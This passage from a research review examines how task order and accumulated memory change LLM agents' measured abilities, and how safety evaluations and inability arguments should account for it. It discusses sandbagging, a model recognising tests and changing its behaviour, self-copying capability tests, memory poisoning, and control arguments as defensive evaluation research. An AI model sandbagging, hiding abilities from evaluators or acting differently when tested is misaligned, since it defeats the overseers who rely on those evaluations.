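LifeMem and the guessing experiment by Li and colleagues are stronger evidence, since both fed recorded attempts into memory, so no attempt could fail because an earlier one was missing. Both still found order effects of about 4 points, so an order effect doesn't require prerequisites. It is unknown whether prerequisites make the effect larger when only memory carries over between tasks, because neither EvoLink-Bench nor the benchmark by Guan and colleagues has scores for different orders.

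### Errors that spread through memory

A second possibility is that early failures leave bad entries in memory, which cause more failures and more bad entries. The most detailed study of this process, *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025), kept the tasks and the starting memory the same and varied the rule for what the agent stores.

They tested three agents, mostly with GPT-4o-mini. The first wrote code to answer 2,392 questions about hospital records, using four past cases for each question. The second predicted a car's path in 2,000 driving scenes, using one past case for each scene. The third identified the type of attack in 1,200 samples of network traffic, using three past cases for each sample. Each agent began with 100 or 180 examples.

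Under one rule, the agent kept only these starting examples. Under the others, it added every attempt, only the attempts that a language model judged good, or only those that matched the true answer. The check against the true answer stood in for a careful human reviewer. The table gives the percentage of successes, and its last two rows add a rule for deleting entries.

| What the memory contains | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
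|---|---|---|---|
| Starting examples only | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Every attempt | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Attempts a model judged good | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Attempts the true answer confirmed | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |
| Judged good, with deletion | 32.0 | 34.0 | 53.1 |
| Confirmed, with deletion | 42.7 | 51.8 | 67.7 |

Storing everything did worse than storing nothing new, and the difference was clear for hospital records and driving. The quality of the entries mattered more than their number. In the driving test, the memories of judged and confirmed attempts ended at almost the same size (1,161 and 1,178 entries), but the agent with confirmed attempts scored 13.9 points higher. Xiong and colleagues report one score for each rule, without repeats, so the differences among the first four rows for network attacks could be luck. The gaps of 18 and 26 points between storing everything and storing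 confirmed attempts are unlikely to be.

They attribute the results to "experience-following", an agent's tendency to produce output similar to a stored output when the new task closely resembles the stored one. For the hospital agent, they measured this with software for detecting copied code. The correlation alone is weak evidence of copying, because similar tasks often have similar correct answers. The correlation also uses averages accumulated over a run, and task similarity and output similarity can both rise just because the memory is growing.

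A further driving test gives more direct evidence of the cause. For each task, the agent retrieved the same past cases, but with the true path in place of its stored one. Performance improved immediately. When the agent stored every attempt or every judged attempt, the gap then widened over the run, as expected if errors compound. When it stored only confirmed attempts, the gap closed, and by about the 2,000th task the agent did slightly better with its own stored paths than with the true ones.

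Another test added random errors to the starting examples, and performance fell within 500 tasks even when the agent added nothing to memory. This shows that bad entries hurt performance, but not that they lead to more bad entries, since the memory never changed.

A memory with many errors doesn't always hurt performance, either. The hospital agent added about 1,780 judged attempts to its memory but answered only about 750 questions correctly, so well over half of those entries must have been wrong. It still scored nearly twice as high as it did with the starting examples. The only judge was the agent's own signal that it had finished, so perhaps leaving out unfinished attempts was enough to help.

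Correct entries can also mislead. The deletion rule removes an entry once the agent has retrieved it a minimum number of times (about five) and the tasks that used it have gone badly on average. If entry $i$ has been used $n_i$ times and $u_m$ is the score of the $m$-th task that used it, the agent deletes the entry when

$$\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{m=1}^{n_i}u_m\le\beta,$$

where $\beta$ is a fixed threshold. For hospital records, deletion raised the score with confirmed attempts from 38.9 to 42.7 percent, although every entry it could remove had produced the right answer. The deleted entries looked as similar to the new tasks as the others did, but the agent's code resembled them less. In the version published at the computational-linguistics conference ACL in 2026, Xiong and colleagues describe these as seemingly correct cases with limited or even misleading value. An attempt can reach the right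 answer by a method that fails elsewhere, as the haversine shortcut did on WebArena. When the unreliable judge also controlled deletion, the score fell by 3 points for driving and 7.6 for network attacks.

In the study's one test of task order, Xiong and colleagues sorted the hospital and driving tasks into three clusters of similar tasks and ran the clusters one after another. Scores stayed close to those from the unsorted order. But the unsorted runs used for comparison covered only one of the storage rules, so we can't tell from this test whether careless storage makes order matter more.

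### Do bad lessons explain the order effects?

If they do, hard tasks early in a stream should cause lasting damage when the agent stores its failures, and much less damage when it stores only real successes. Evo-Memory and DSMentor differ in the predicted direction. Evo-Memory's agents apparently kept only successes in the order comparison, and hard-first came out ahead. DSMentor kept its failures, and easy-first did slightly better. But DSMentor labeled those failures as incorrect, and removing the failures lowered Llama's score on every problem set. The stored failures therefore probably helped more than they hurt.

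The WebArena results fit this explanation less well. In the re-test by Ye and colleagues, Agent Workflow Memory stored routines only from attempts that the benchmark scored as successful, so it had no lessons from failures to spread. It still lost nearly as much from shuffling as ReasoningBank, which does store such lessons. Bad lessons from failures might explain ReasoningBank's extra loss of about 1.4 points, but they can hardly explain the loss that both methods share. The repair that gave ReasoningBank better information recovered less than half of its loss, as we would expect if bad lessons were only part of the problem.

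This explanation cannot apply to LifeMem or to the guessing experiment, where a failure early in the stream could not cause a later one.

### Whole memory or selected entries

An agent that reads its entire memory before each task has to deal with any irrelevant advice in it. This explanation only roughly fits the results for ACE, which puts its whole playbook in the prompt. ACE scored lower on the mixed stream than on the sequential one, by 2.1 points with GPT-5.4, 3.7 with Gemini and 4.7 with Claude. Gemini had by far the shortest playbook but not the smallest drop.

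When tasks differ in difficulty instead of domain, retrieval gives no such protection. In Evo-Memory, ExpRAG, which retrieves the most similar attempts, had by far the largest order effect, while ExpRecent, which shows the latest records whether or not they are relevant, was hardly affected. On WebArena, ReasoningBank, which uses retrieval, lost more than Agent Workflow Memory, which does not. A plausible reason is that retrieval can keep irrelevant advice out of the prompt but can't supply a useful case that the agent hasn't stored yet, and the order of difficulty determines which cases it has stored by the time it needs them.

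### Variety in the early memory

Li and colleagues found that guesses were better when tasks were shuffled, which they attribute to a more varied early memory, while LifeMem did better when similar tasks were grouped. These results are compatible because Li and colleagues scored guesses during the task stream, when early variety matters most, while LifeMem was tested after the stream ended.

In the guessing experiment, the best version of the memory also beat having no memory on all six benchmarks in all three orders, though the size of the gain changed with the order.

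Variety doesn't explain the WebArena results. Shuffling presumably left the early memory at least as varied as before, and scores fell.

### The strength of the base model

Ye and colleagues argue that memory helps strong agents less. Agent Workflow Memory had earlier raised a Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent's score on WebArena from 32.7 to 36.3 percent, but it did not help the stronger GPT-5-mini agent that Ye and colleagues used.

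The order effect does not follow the pattern claimed for the memory gain. Of the three models that ran ReasoningBank on WebArena, the one with the highest baseline lost the most from shuffling, but the one with the lowest baseline lost the second most. ACE's loss from mixing was also largest with the strongest model. LifeMem's order effect was less than a point smaller with the stronger of its two models.

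The base model's strength can still affect whether an order effect looks like a failure. ReasoningBank's original gain with Gemini 2.5 Pro was 7.2 points. If shuffling had lowered the score by 6 points, a gain of 1.2 points would have remained. When the gain is only 1.5 points, the same drop puts the agent 4.5 points below its baseline. Gains therefore vanish under shuffling partly because the gain in the default order was small.

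### True and self-generated feedback

Unreliable feedback does not seem to be the main cause of order effects. AgentStream's agents judged their own work, yet its average order effect is the smallest in the table. WebArena's agents lost the most from shuffling, even though they received the benchmark's own verdicts. Those verdicts contained some errors, but surely fewer than a model's judgments would.

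Feedback affects how high agents score. Moving from judged to confirmed attempts raised the hospital agent's score by 7.5 points and the driving agent's by 13.9. But ReasoningBank did about equally well whether its simulated judge was 70 or 90 percent accurate, perhaps because its memories hold general advice rather than whole attempts. An agent that sees a whole past attempt can copy its mistakes, whereas general advice may remain sensible even when the verdict behind it was wrong. None of these experiments varied feedback and task order together, so they can't show whether poor feedback makes order matter more.

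### Cases that remain unexplained

None of these causes explains the largest part of the WebArena loss. Ye and colleagues suspect that it comes from the tasks, the memory design and the model acting together. Changes that agents leave on the sites could also be a cause.

It is also unclear why ExpRAG does better when hard tasks come first. ExpRAG doesn't store failures, which could explain why this order does no harm, but not why it leads by 12 points. Wei and colleagues suggest that agents learn more from hard tasks, but this hasn't been tested.

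In the trading simulation, reversing the order of the episodes hurt SkillOpt and helped SkillBoost. No property of the order can explain this difference by itself, so the cause must involve the methods themselves or luck in how the model wrote the instructions.

### An experiment that could separate the causes

The existing studies differ in tasks, models, memory methods and feedback all at once. A better experiment would hold the tasks, models and memory methods fixed, and independently vary how deeply tasks depend on earlier ones and how reliable the agent's feedback is.

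An evaluator could write 200 tasks for invented software, whose rules no model could know from training. Each task would reveal a rule that some later tasks need. The test would have two versions with the same tasks and correct answers. In the shallow version, each task's description would state the rules it requires, while in the deep version the agent would have to remember them from earlier tasks. The tasks would have to be hard enough that an agent given all the rules still failed a good share of them. Otherwise, agents would score too high on the shallow version for task order to make a difference.

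In half the runs, the agent would receive the true result of each attempt as feedback. In the other half, one result in four would be reversed at random, which is close to the error rate of ReasoningBank's own judge. The official score would always use the true results. *Just-in-Time Memory* already separates feedback from scoring, using a model's verdicts to update memory and the benchmark's checker to score. It also updates memory only after each batch of tasks, and the makeup of the batches affects the score, so the agent in this experiment should update after every task. Resetting the software between tasks would ensure that only memory carries over.

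Let $E(d,f)$ be the score with prerequisites first minus the average score over several shuffles, at depth $d$ with feedback $f$. The effect of prerequisites is then

$$E(\text{deep},\text{true})-E(\text{shallow},\text{true}),$$

and the effect of unreliable feedback is

$$E(\text{shallow},\text{noisy})-E(\text{shallow},\text{true}).$$

If agents store lessons from early failures and those lessons affect later tasks, depth and noisy feedback should reinforce each other. A bad order in the deep version causes many early failures, and noisy feedback leads the agent to store some of them as successes. $E(\text{deep},\text{noisy})$ would then exceed $E(\text{shallow},\text{true})$ by more than the sum of the separate effects of depth and noise.

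The experiment needs 72 runs, or 14,400 attempts, to test one prerequisites-first order and five shuffles three times each in all four conditions. Ye and colleagues paid about three cents a task for GPT-5-mini on WebArena. At that price, the experiment would cost roughly $440, plus the cost of writing and reading the memories. Running it twice, once with an agent that retrieves entries and once with an agent that reads its whole memory, would double the cost and show whether retrieval protects an agent from a bad order or only from unrelated advice.

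## Which order a safety evaluation should use

To judge an agent's safety, an evaluator needs to know how much a favorable task order could raise the agent's abilities, but not why order matters. No single order can establish this. The best approach is probably to run several orders, including some chosen to help the agent, and rely on the highest reproducible score. Shuffling tasks is a good default for research on memory methods, but failing a task in one shuffled order is weak evidence that an agent can't do it.

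### What an inability argument has to establish

*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) defines an inability argument as one that aims to prove a model could not carry out a dangerous action even if it were motivated to and nothing else prevented it. The evidence can be direct, from tests in which the model attempts the action and fails, or indirect, from tests in which it lacks a skill the action requires. Both kinds rely on the assumption that the model did the best it could. A model can also fail because evaluators gave it poor tools or because it underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

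The claim can be very broad. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of a system that is not capable of serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used". For a memory-equipped agent, ordinary use is already a modification. Let $c(M)$ be the agent's success rate on dangerous tasks when it has memory $M$, and let $\tau$ be the threshold that this rate must stay below. A test of a fresh agent measures only $c(\varnothing)$, the rate with an empty memory. An inability claim about the agent in use requires

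$$\max_{M\in\mathcal{R}} c(M) < \tau,$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of memories that the agent could realistically build up. Task order helps determine which memories are in this set. The empty memory belongs to it too, so a memory that makes the agent worse does not make it safer. On WebArena, agents with memory scored about 50 percent after shuffling, but an evaluator should still credit them with the no-memory baseline of 54.8, since a user could simply switch the memory off.

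Developers don't always specify whether memory is part of the system they assessed. In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The case concerned severe harm from a model that covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that a model would need both awareness of its own situation and the stealth of a highly skilled human to cause such harm, and that Gemini lacked at least one of these.

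In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) report that they could not tell whether the assessed system was the language model alone or also included long-term memory, tools and other software. They also did not know how much context the model might accumulate in deployment. They considered the test results moderate evidence that Gemini did poorly on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacked the relevant abilities in deployment. Memory was one of several reasons for doubt. Others included that the tests of situational awareness were narrow and that DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging.

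An inability claim can also go out of date. According to Barrett and colleagues, if a model stays below an alert threshold, DeepMind presumes that any model developed before the next regular test is also safe in that respect. But an agent with memory can become more capable between tests even if its model doesn't change. The reviewers want safety cases to specify what observed behavior would invalidate them. A safety case for an agent with memory could sensibly also specify how much experience it covers. If the evaluator tested the agent after at most 200 tasks, the claim should not cover an agent that has completed 2,000.

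### What good elicitation requires

METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, has published example guidelines for elicitation. They aim for a score that reflects what a model could do with a plausible amount of further improvement, such as better tools or additional training. Under these guidelines, evaluators should give the model the best available tools and agent software, and use the best-performing version if they have several versions of the model or software. In a companion protocol (METR, 2024), evaluators make their improvements on one set of tasks, then run the model on a separate test set with a fixed budget for each task.

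The guidelines seem to assume that each task stands alone, but the same reasoning applies to memory and task order. If an evaluator should choose the best of several versions of the agent software, there seems to be little reason to settle for an arbitrary memory.

Memory also complicates METR's way of sorting failures. "Spurious" failures have an easy fix that works for nearly all tasks, and evaluators should fix them even during the final test. "Real" failures have no obvious fix, and evaluators should leave them in the score after making a serious effort on the practice set. By this standard, a failure is spurious if the agent lacked a general fact that one line in every prompt would supply, such as how its tools work, and real if it lacked a hint about a particular task. But an agent with memory can write itself both kinds of hints, so a failure that looks like a real limit in a fresh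 agent may disappear after ten related tasks.

Memory can also cause spurious failures. METR lists waiting for a confirmation that nobody will give as a failure with an easy fix. Ye and colleagues found advice about user confirmation 26 times in the memories from three runs on WebArena. An evaluator following METR's guidelines would remove such advice and rerun the tasks before counting the failures as evidence that the agent can't do them.

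At the end, METR asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically and don't expect another team to do significantly better. This would be difficult to declare after trying only one task order. However, METR described its guidelines as informed guesses and had not yet carried out a full evaluation by this method.

### Current tests of dangerous capabilities

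No published dangerous-capability evaluation appears to carry an agent's memory from one task to the next or compare different task orders. Developers may have run such tests without publishing them.

Two recent evaluations illustrate the usual approach. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test of offensive hacking with 10 long tasks and 40 that each examine one skill, and rates the model's ability as "competent but clearly bounded". *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) includes a test of whether a model could copy itself to other computers. The test divides the process into steps, such as finding the agent's files, retrieving the model's weights and copying files between machines, and combines the success rates into one estimate. The evaluators shuffle the answer options in their multiple-choice questions to prevent a bias toward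 certain positions, which is unrelated to task order.

Both evaluations seem to treat tasks as independent, which could miss an important gain in self-copying. An agent that has worked out how to move files between two machines may find it easier to start a program on the second one, just as solving A helped with B in the invented example. Success rates measured on a fresh agent at each step would not include that gain.

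### Two different mistakes

A researcher developing a memory method risks crediting the method with a gain that came from a convenient task order. Averaging over many shuffled orders guards against this mistake, so that average is the right number to report for this purpose. Ye and colleagues recommend reporting several runs and several random orders, partly because real users may submit tasks in any order. They expect a sound method to score at least as well as the no-memory baseline even when the order is unhelpful.

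For a safety evaluator, the more serious mistake is to declare an agent incapable when it would have passed the threshold with the tasks in a different order. Finding no gain from memory on a shuffled stream doesn't rule this out. SkillOpt, for example, did worse than its baseline in one order of the trading episodes and better in another. Lin and colleagues recommend testing the same tasks in several orders.

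### Ways to choose the order

Giving the agent tasks in an order that resembles real use tests it in the state in which people will use it. An evaluator who has records from an earlier version can replay its tasks in the order they arrived. That order may be neither shuffled nor sorted. A programmer might spend a week on one project and then move to another, which is closer to AgentStream's sequential arrangement than to its mixed one. But an agent with many users has many orders of use, and results from a typical order are a poor guide to results from the most favorable one. Developers may not know who the users will be. DeepMind's safety case covered "internal deployment", and Barrett and colleagues could not establish whether this meant a few teams or all of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees. Someone who wants the agent to do harm is also unlikely to use it in a typical way.

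An easy-first curriculum saves compute because the evaluator runs one sorted order instead of many random ones. It suits tasks with prerequisites, and DSMentor's small but fairly consistent gains give it some support. Real users may not sort their tasks this way, but that is a weaker objection to a test of inability than to a forecast of average performance, because a claim of inability must also hold for users who prepare the agent well. A more serious problem is that the curriculum may not help. Hard-first order did better in Evo-Memory, and some difficulty ratings produced an easy-first order that did worse than random on LeetCode. If the agent still fails after an easy-first stream, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent lacks the capability or the curriculum was poor.

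Letting the agent choose its tasks removes the need for difficulty ratings and lets it return to tasks it has failed. It is also the most realistic arrangement if the worry is an agent that improves itself without supervision. In *PREPING* and *Daedalus*, agents that practised on self-proposed tasks did about as well as those that practised on given ones. The main objection is that choosing tasks gives the agent a new way to sandbag. In an ordinary test, a model can hide an ability only by failing tasks it could do, but a model that chooses its own practice can avoid acquiring the ability, so its failure on the final test would be genuine. Even a model that isn't trying to deceive may avoid practising dangerous tasks because its training discourages it. METR classes ethical refusals as spurious failures, because a small amount of further training would probably remove them.

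For misuse, the task order that most closely matches the threat is one a determined user would choose. METR points out that if a developer releases a model widely, users may try many ways to bring out its abilities. If the agent has a memory, a user could put prerequisite tasks first, delete bad advice from its memory, and restore an earlier copy if a later one does worse. The user could also load a memory built by someone else's agent.

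Lin and colleagues show that such transfers can work. They took trading instructions that SkillBoost had developed with Qwen3.8-Max and gave them to three other models. The instructions raised Qwen3.8-27B's score by 1.96 points. Training it on Qwen3.8-Max's attempts, which changes its weights, raised its score by only slightly more, 2.19 points. The other two models gained just 0.27 and 0.03 points from the instructions, so the benefit depends heavily on which model receives them.

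When an evaluator imitates a determined user, the result depends on the evaluator's skill and patience. The evaluator can also help too much, since anyone who writes the difficult steps into the memory has done the dangerous work for the agent. A reasonable rule would let the evaluator choose and order tasks, delete memory entries and restore old copies of the memory, but not write solutions.

Finally, the evaluator can run several orders and report the highest result. This is the closest equivalent of METR's rule to use the best-performing version. It is useful because the evaluator doesn't need to know in advance which order will help, and reversing the order of the trading episodes helped one method and harmed another. But each extra order requires another run, and the highest of many scores tends to be high partly by luck.

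To support a claim that an agent cannot do something, it makes sense to combine some random orders, at least one curriculum, a stream of tasks the agent proposes itself, and, if misuse is the concern, tasks from a determined user. The highest confirmed result from any of them is then the best estimate of what the agent can do. An order that resembles real use is better for estimating how often an agent would cause harm in normal operation.

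### How many random orders are enough?

Imagine ranking all possible orders of a set of tasks by how capable they leave the agent, and call the top tenth favorable. A random order misses the top tenth with probability 0.9. The chance that at least one of $n$ independent random orders falls in it is therefore

$$P = 1-0.9^n.$$

The table gives this probability, along with the same calculation for the top hundredth.

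| Random orders tested | Chance of at least one in the top tenth | Chance of at least one in the top hundredth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 2 | 19% | 2% |
| 5 | 41% | 5% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% |
| 29 | 95% | 25% |
| 299 | nearly 100% | 95% |

The WebArena re-test used two shuffles of the task order. Two shuffles would include a favorable order only about one time in five, and an evaluator would need 29 for a 95 percent chance of including one.

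Deployed agents can encounter far more task orders than any evaluation tests. If a developer runs 1,000 copies of an agent, each with its own memory and an independent random task order, about 100 of them will get an order in the top tenth and about ten will get one in the top hundredth.

How much this matters depends on how widely scores vary between orders. On the AppWorld tasks in AgentStream, the standard deviation due to order was roughly 2.6 points. If the effect follows a normal distribution, the best of two random orders would score about 1.5 points above average, the best of ten about 4.0, and the best of 1,000 about 8.4. An evaluator who tests ten orders would therefore need to add at least four points to the best score to account for the luckiest of 1,000 copies. This margin is very uncertain because it depends on the extreme end of a distribution that nobody has measured.

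The copies may also not be independent. Users of one product often have similar tasks, which would make their task orders more alike. If all the copies share one memory, there is one order, but the memory grows 1,000 times as fast, and a short test stream would cover very little of the period over which it is used.

Random sampling is a poor way to find an order that someone could plan. Suppose a dangerous skill requires five tasks in one particular sequence. A random order has them in that sequence once in 120 times, so 29 random orders would all miss it with probability

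$$\left(\frac{119}{120}\right)^{29}\approx 0.78.$$

An evaluator who knows the sequence can include it by testing a single order. This is the main reason to test a curriculum, or the order a determined user would choose, in addition to random orders.

### Repeating the best result

The formula above gives the chance that a favorable order is among those tested. It doesn't identify which one, because each score is partly due to chance. The AppWorld data implied a standard deviation of about 2.2 points from chance alone. If order made no difference, the best of ten single runs would still be about 3.4 points above the average.

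Suppose order does matter, with the standard deviation of 2.6 points. Order and chance together then give a standard deviation of about 3.4, and the best of ten runs would on average be 5.2 points above the mean. The share of this lead that comes from the order is

$$5.2\times\frac{2.6^2}{2.6^2+2.2^2}\approx 3.0 \text{ points}.$$

The other 2.2 points are luck and would disappear in a repeat. Before attributing the best order's score to the order, the evaluator should therefore rerun it from an empty memory with new random seeds, which are the numbers that determine the random choices in the model's output.

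A safety evaluator should rebuild the memory in the same order and, separately, retest the saved memory from the original lucky run with fresh seeds. The second test matters because the saved memory is a file that a user can copy and load. If the agent still performs well with that file on new tasks, it has the ability, whether the task order or luck produced the memory.

The retest should cover many attempts and varied tasks, as an experiment by Lin and colleagues illustrates. They ran one SkillBoost document 50 times on each of two trading episodes. On the episode similar to those the agent had learned from, the document beat the baseline 43 times, so a single test would have missed this gain about one time in seven. On the episode with changed conditions, it did worse than the baseline 48 times, so repeating only the first episode would have given a precise but misleading estimate of the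 document's value.

### Bad orders and rejected improvements

A favorable task order is the wrong one for testing another danger, that the agent learns something false and acts on it. In an appendix on safety, Lin and colleagues warn that one wrong memory update can affect many later decisions, even in situations unlike the one that led to the update.

The appendix draws on a test of two rules for saving revisions, a permissive one and one that required each revision to pass checks on earlier cases. The checks reduced the rate of harmful updates from 12.4 to 6.2 percent but raised the rate of missed improvements from zero to 16.5 percent. With either rule, the agent's own validation agreed with results on unseen episodes only about 56 percent of the time. The stricter rule made the agent more cautious but no better at telling good revisions from bad ones.

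Missed improvements are a concern for claims that an agent cannot do something, because a user could keep a memory revision that the agent rejected. When the agent proposed four revisions at a time instead of one, the best revision was 0.50 points better, but the gap between it and the revision the agent saved grew by 0.16 points. An evaluator who tests only the memory that the agent chose to keep may therefore underestimate what the agent could do with its own experience.

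To limit the harm from wrong updates, the appendix recommends storing the evidence behind each instruction, testing updates on independent tasks, and keeping old versions so developers can undo changes. Lin and colleagues caution that nobody was trying to mislead the agents in their task streams. They did not test whether an attacker could plant false entries in memory or hide instructions in text the agent reads. They therefore present their results as evidence that learning from memory creates measurable risks, and do not claim that any of the methods is safe.

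An evaluator worried about such mistakes should look at the lowest scores as well as the highest, because most of the damage can occur in a few streams. Ye and colleagues suggest testing a new method on clearly specified tasks first, then on poorly specified ones, to estimate its worst-case performance.

### A sample design

No published protocol covers all of these points, but the recommendations of METR, Lin and colleagues, and Ye and colleagues can be combined into one. The numbers below are only illustrative.

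The evaluator first specifies the system, including the model, the tools, the memory method and any limit on the memory's size. The tasks are in three separate sets: 200 for the agent to learn from, 50 for comparing the resulting memories, and 100 for the final test. Without this separation, the evaluator might choose a memory that happens to suit the final tasks. The environment resets between tasks.

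| Condition | Runs | Practice attempts | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 3 | None | Measures the fresh agent |
| Shuffled | 10 orders, one run each | 2,000 | Estimates the average and the spread |
| Easy-first | 3 | 600 | Tests a planned order |
| Self-proposed | 3 | 600 | Lets the agent direct its own practice |

In the self-proposed condition, the agent gets the same number of attempts as in the other conditions, may repeat tasks, and never sees the comparison or final tasks. If misuse is a concern, the evaluator adds a condition in which a skilled person chooses the order.

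The evaluator freezes a copy of each memory after 50, 100, 150 and 200 attempts and tests every copy on the 50 comparison tasks. Testing only the last copy could miss an earlier peak in performance. In one set of trading tests, Lin and colleagues changed a market rule partway through the stream. SkillBoost was 0.38 points above the baseline after one episode under the new rule and about level with it after two. SkillOpt went from 0.56 points below the baseline to 0.44 above it. These changes were not statistically reliable, but Chen and colleagues also saw performance decline after a peak, as did Edy and colleagues.

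For the final test, the evaluator takes the memory with the highest score and rebuilds it three times from an empty memory, using the same task order and new seeds. If the original came from a self-proposed stream, the evaluator replays the recorded tasks. The agent then attempts the 100 final tasks with the original memory, with each of the three rebuilt memories, and with no memory.

The 16 runs with memory need 3,200 attempts for practice and another 3,200 to test the frozen copies. The no-memory condition adds 150, rebuilding the best memory adds up to 600, and the final test adds 500, for a total of up to 7,650. At the three cents a task that Ye and colleagues paid for GPT-5-mini on WebArena, the attempts would cost about $230. At $10 each, which may be closer to the cost of long hacking tasks with a leading model, they would cost about $76,500. Writing the memories should add little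 to this. In the main experiments by Lin and colleagues, creating and revising memories used only about 6 percent of the 1.84 billion tokens (the units of text that a model processes).

Increasing the number of shuffled orders from 10 to 29 would add 7,600 attempts and roughly double the cost. An evaluator with a limited budget should probably cut shuffles before dropping the planned or self-proposed conditions, because a few more random orders are unlikely to reproduce a useful sequence that a person could design.

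The evaluator also needs evidence that the procedure can detect a gain. METR recommends trying an evaluation on a reference model to see whether the score is reasonable. To check a memory evaluation, an evaluator could run the same procedure on harmless tasks in which early solutions clearly help with later ones. If the agent gains nothing on those tasks, the memory method or the setup is too weak to support any conclusion about dangerous tasks.

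### What would count as evidence of inability

The design would support a claim that the agent lacks the capability if the highest confirmed score stayed well below the threshold, more practice had stopped raising the scores, and the harmless tasks showed that the memory method works. If the agent fails all 100 final tasks with its best memory, the evaluator can be 95 percent confident that its success rate on similar tasks is below about 3 percent, because an agent with a 3 percent success rate would fail 100 independent tasks only about 5 percent of the time.

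Whether 3 percent is low enough depends on how much harm one success could do. At that rate, a user who made 100 independent attempts would have about a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. An agent with memory could then store the successful method and might repeat it far more reliably. Evaluators may therefore need a lower threshold for an agent that can remember its successes than for a fresh agent.

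The question would also remain open if a single shuffled stream showed no memory gain, or if scores in a self-proposed run were still rising at the last test. Very uneven results should also make the evaluator cautious. METR gives the example of an agent that scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of ten on the same task, which may point to a fault in the task or in the elicitation. An average below the threshold would not settle the question if some runs were above it.

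If the saved memory passes the threshold when retested, the inability claim fails, even if all three rebuilt memories stay below it. Their low scores would show that the ability is hard to reproduce, but a user with the original file would not need to reproduce it.

Even a clearly negative result applies only to the memory method and amount of experience that the evaluator tested. Barrett and colleagues argue more generally that behavioral tests, without insight into a model's inner workings, can't provide enough assurance for a high-stakes deployment.

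A developer can reduce the dependence on such tests by restricting the memory. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* distinguishes inability arguments from control arguments, which accept that a system could cause serious harm but rely on restrictions to prevent it. For example, the developer could clear the memory after every task. A test of a fresh agent would then match the agent in use, as long as the agent couldn't save notes elsewhere. The developer would lose the benefits of memory, but limiting its size or regularly reviewing its contents instead might preserve some of them.

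*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reworks DeepMind's safety case to rely mainly on control mechanisms and other safeguards. Many of the objections it lists would defeat an argument from inability alone but are less serious for the revised case. One is that a model could recognize a test and change its behavior. This remains an open problem for the inability argument but does not affect the parts of the case that rely on control. According to the paper, there is a strong case for dropping the inability argument altogether.
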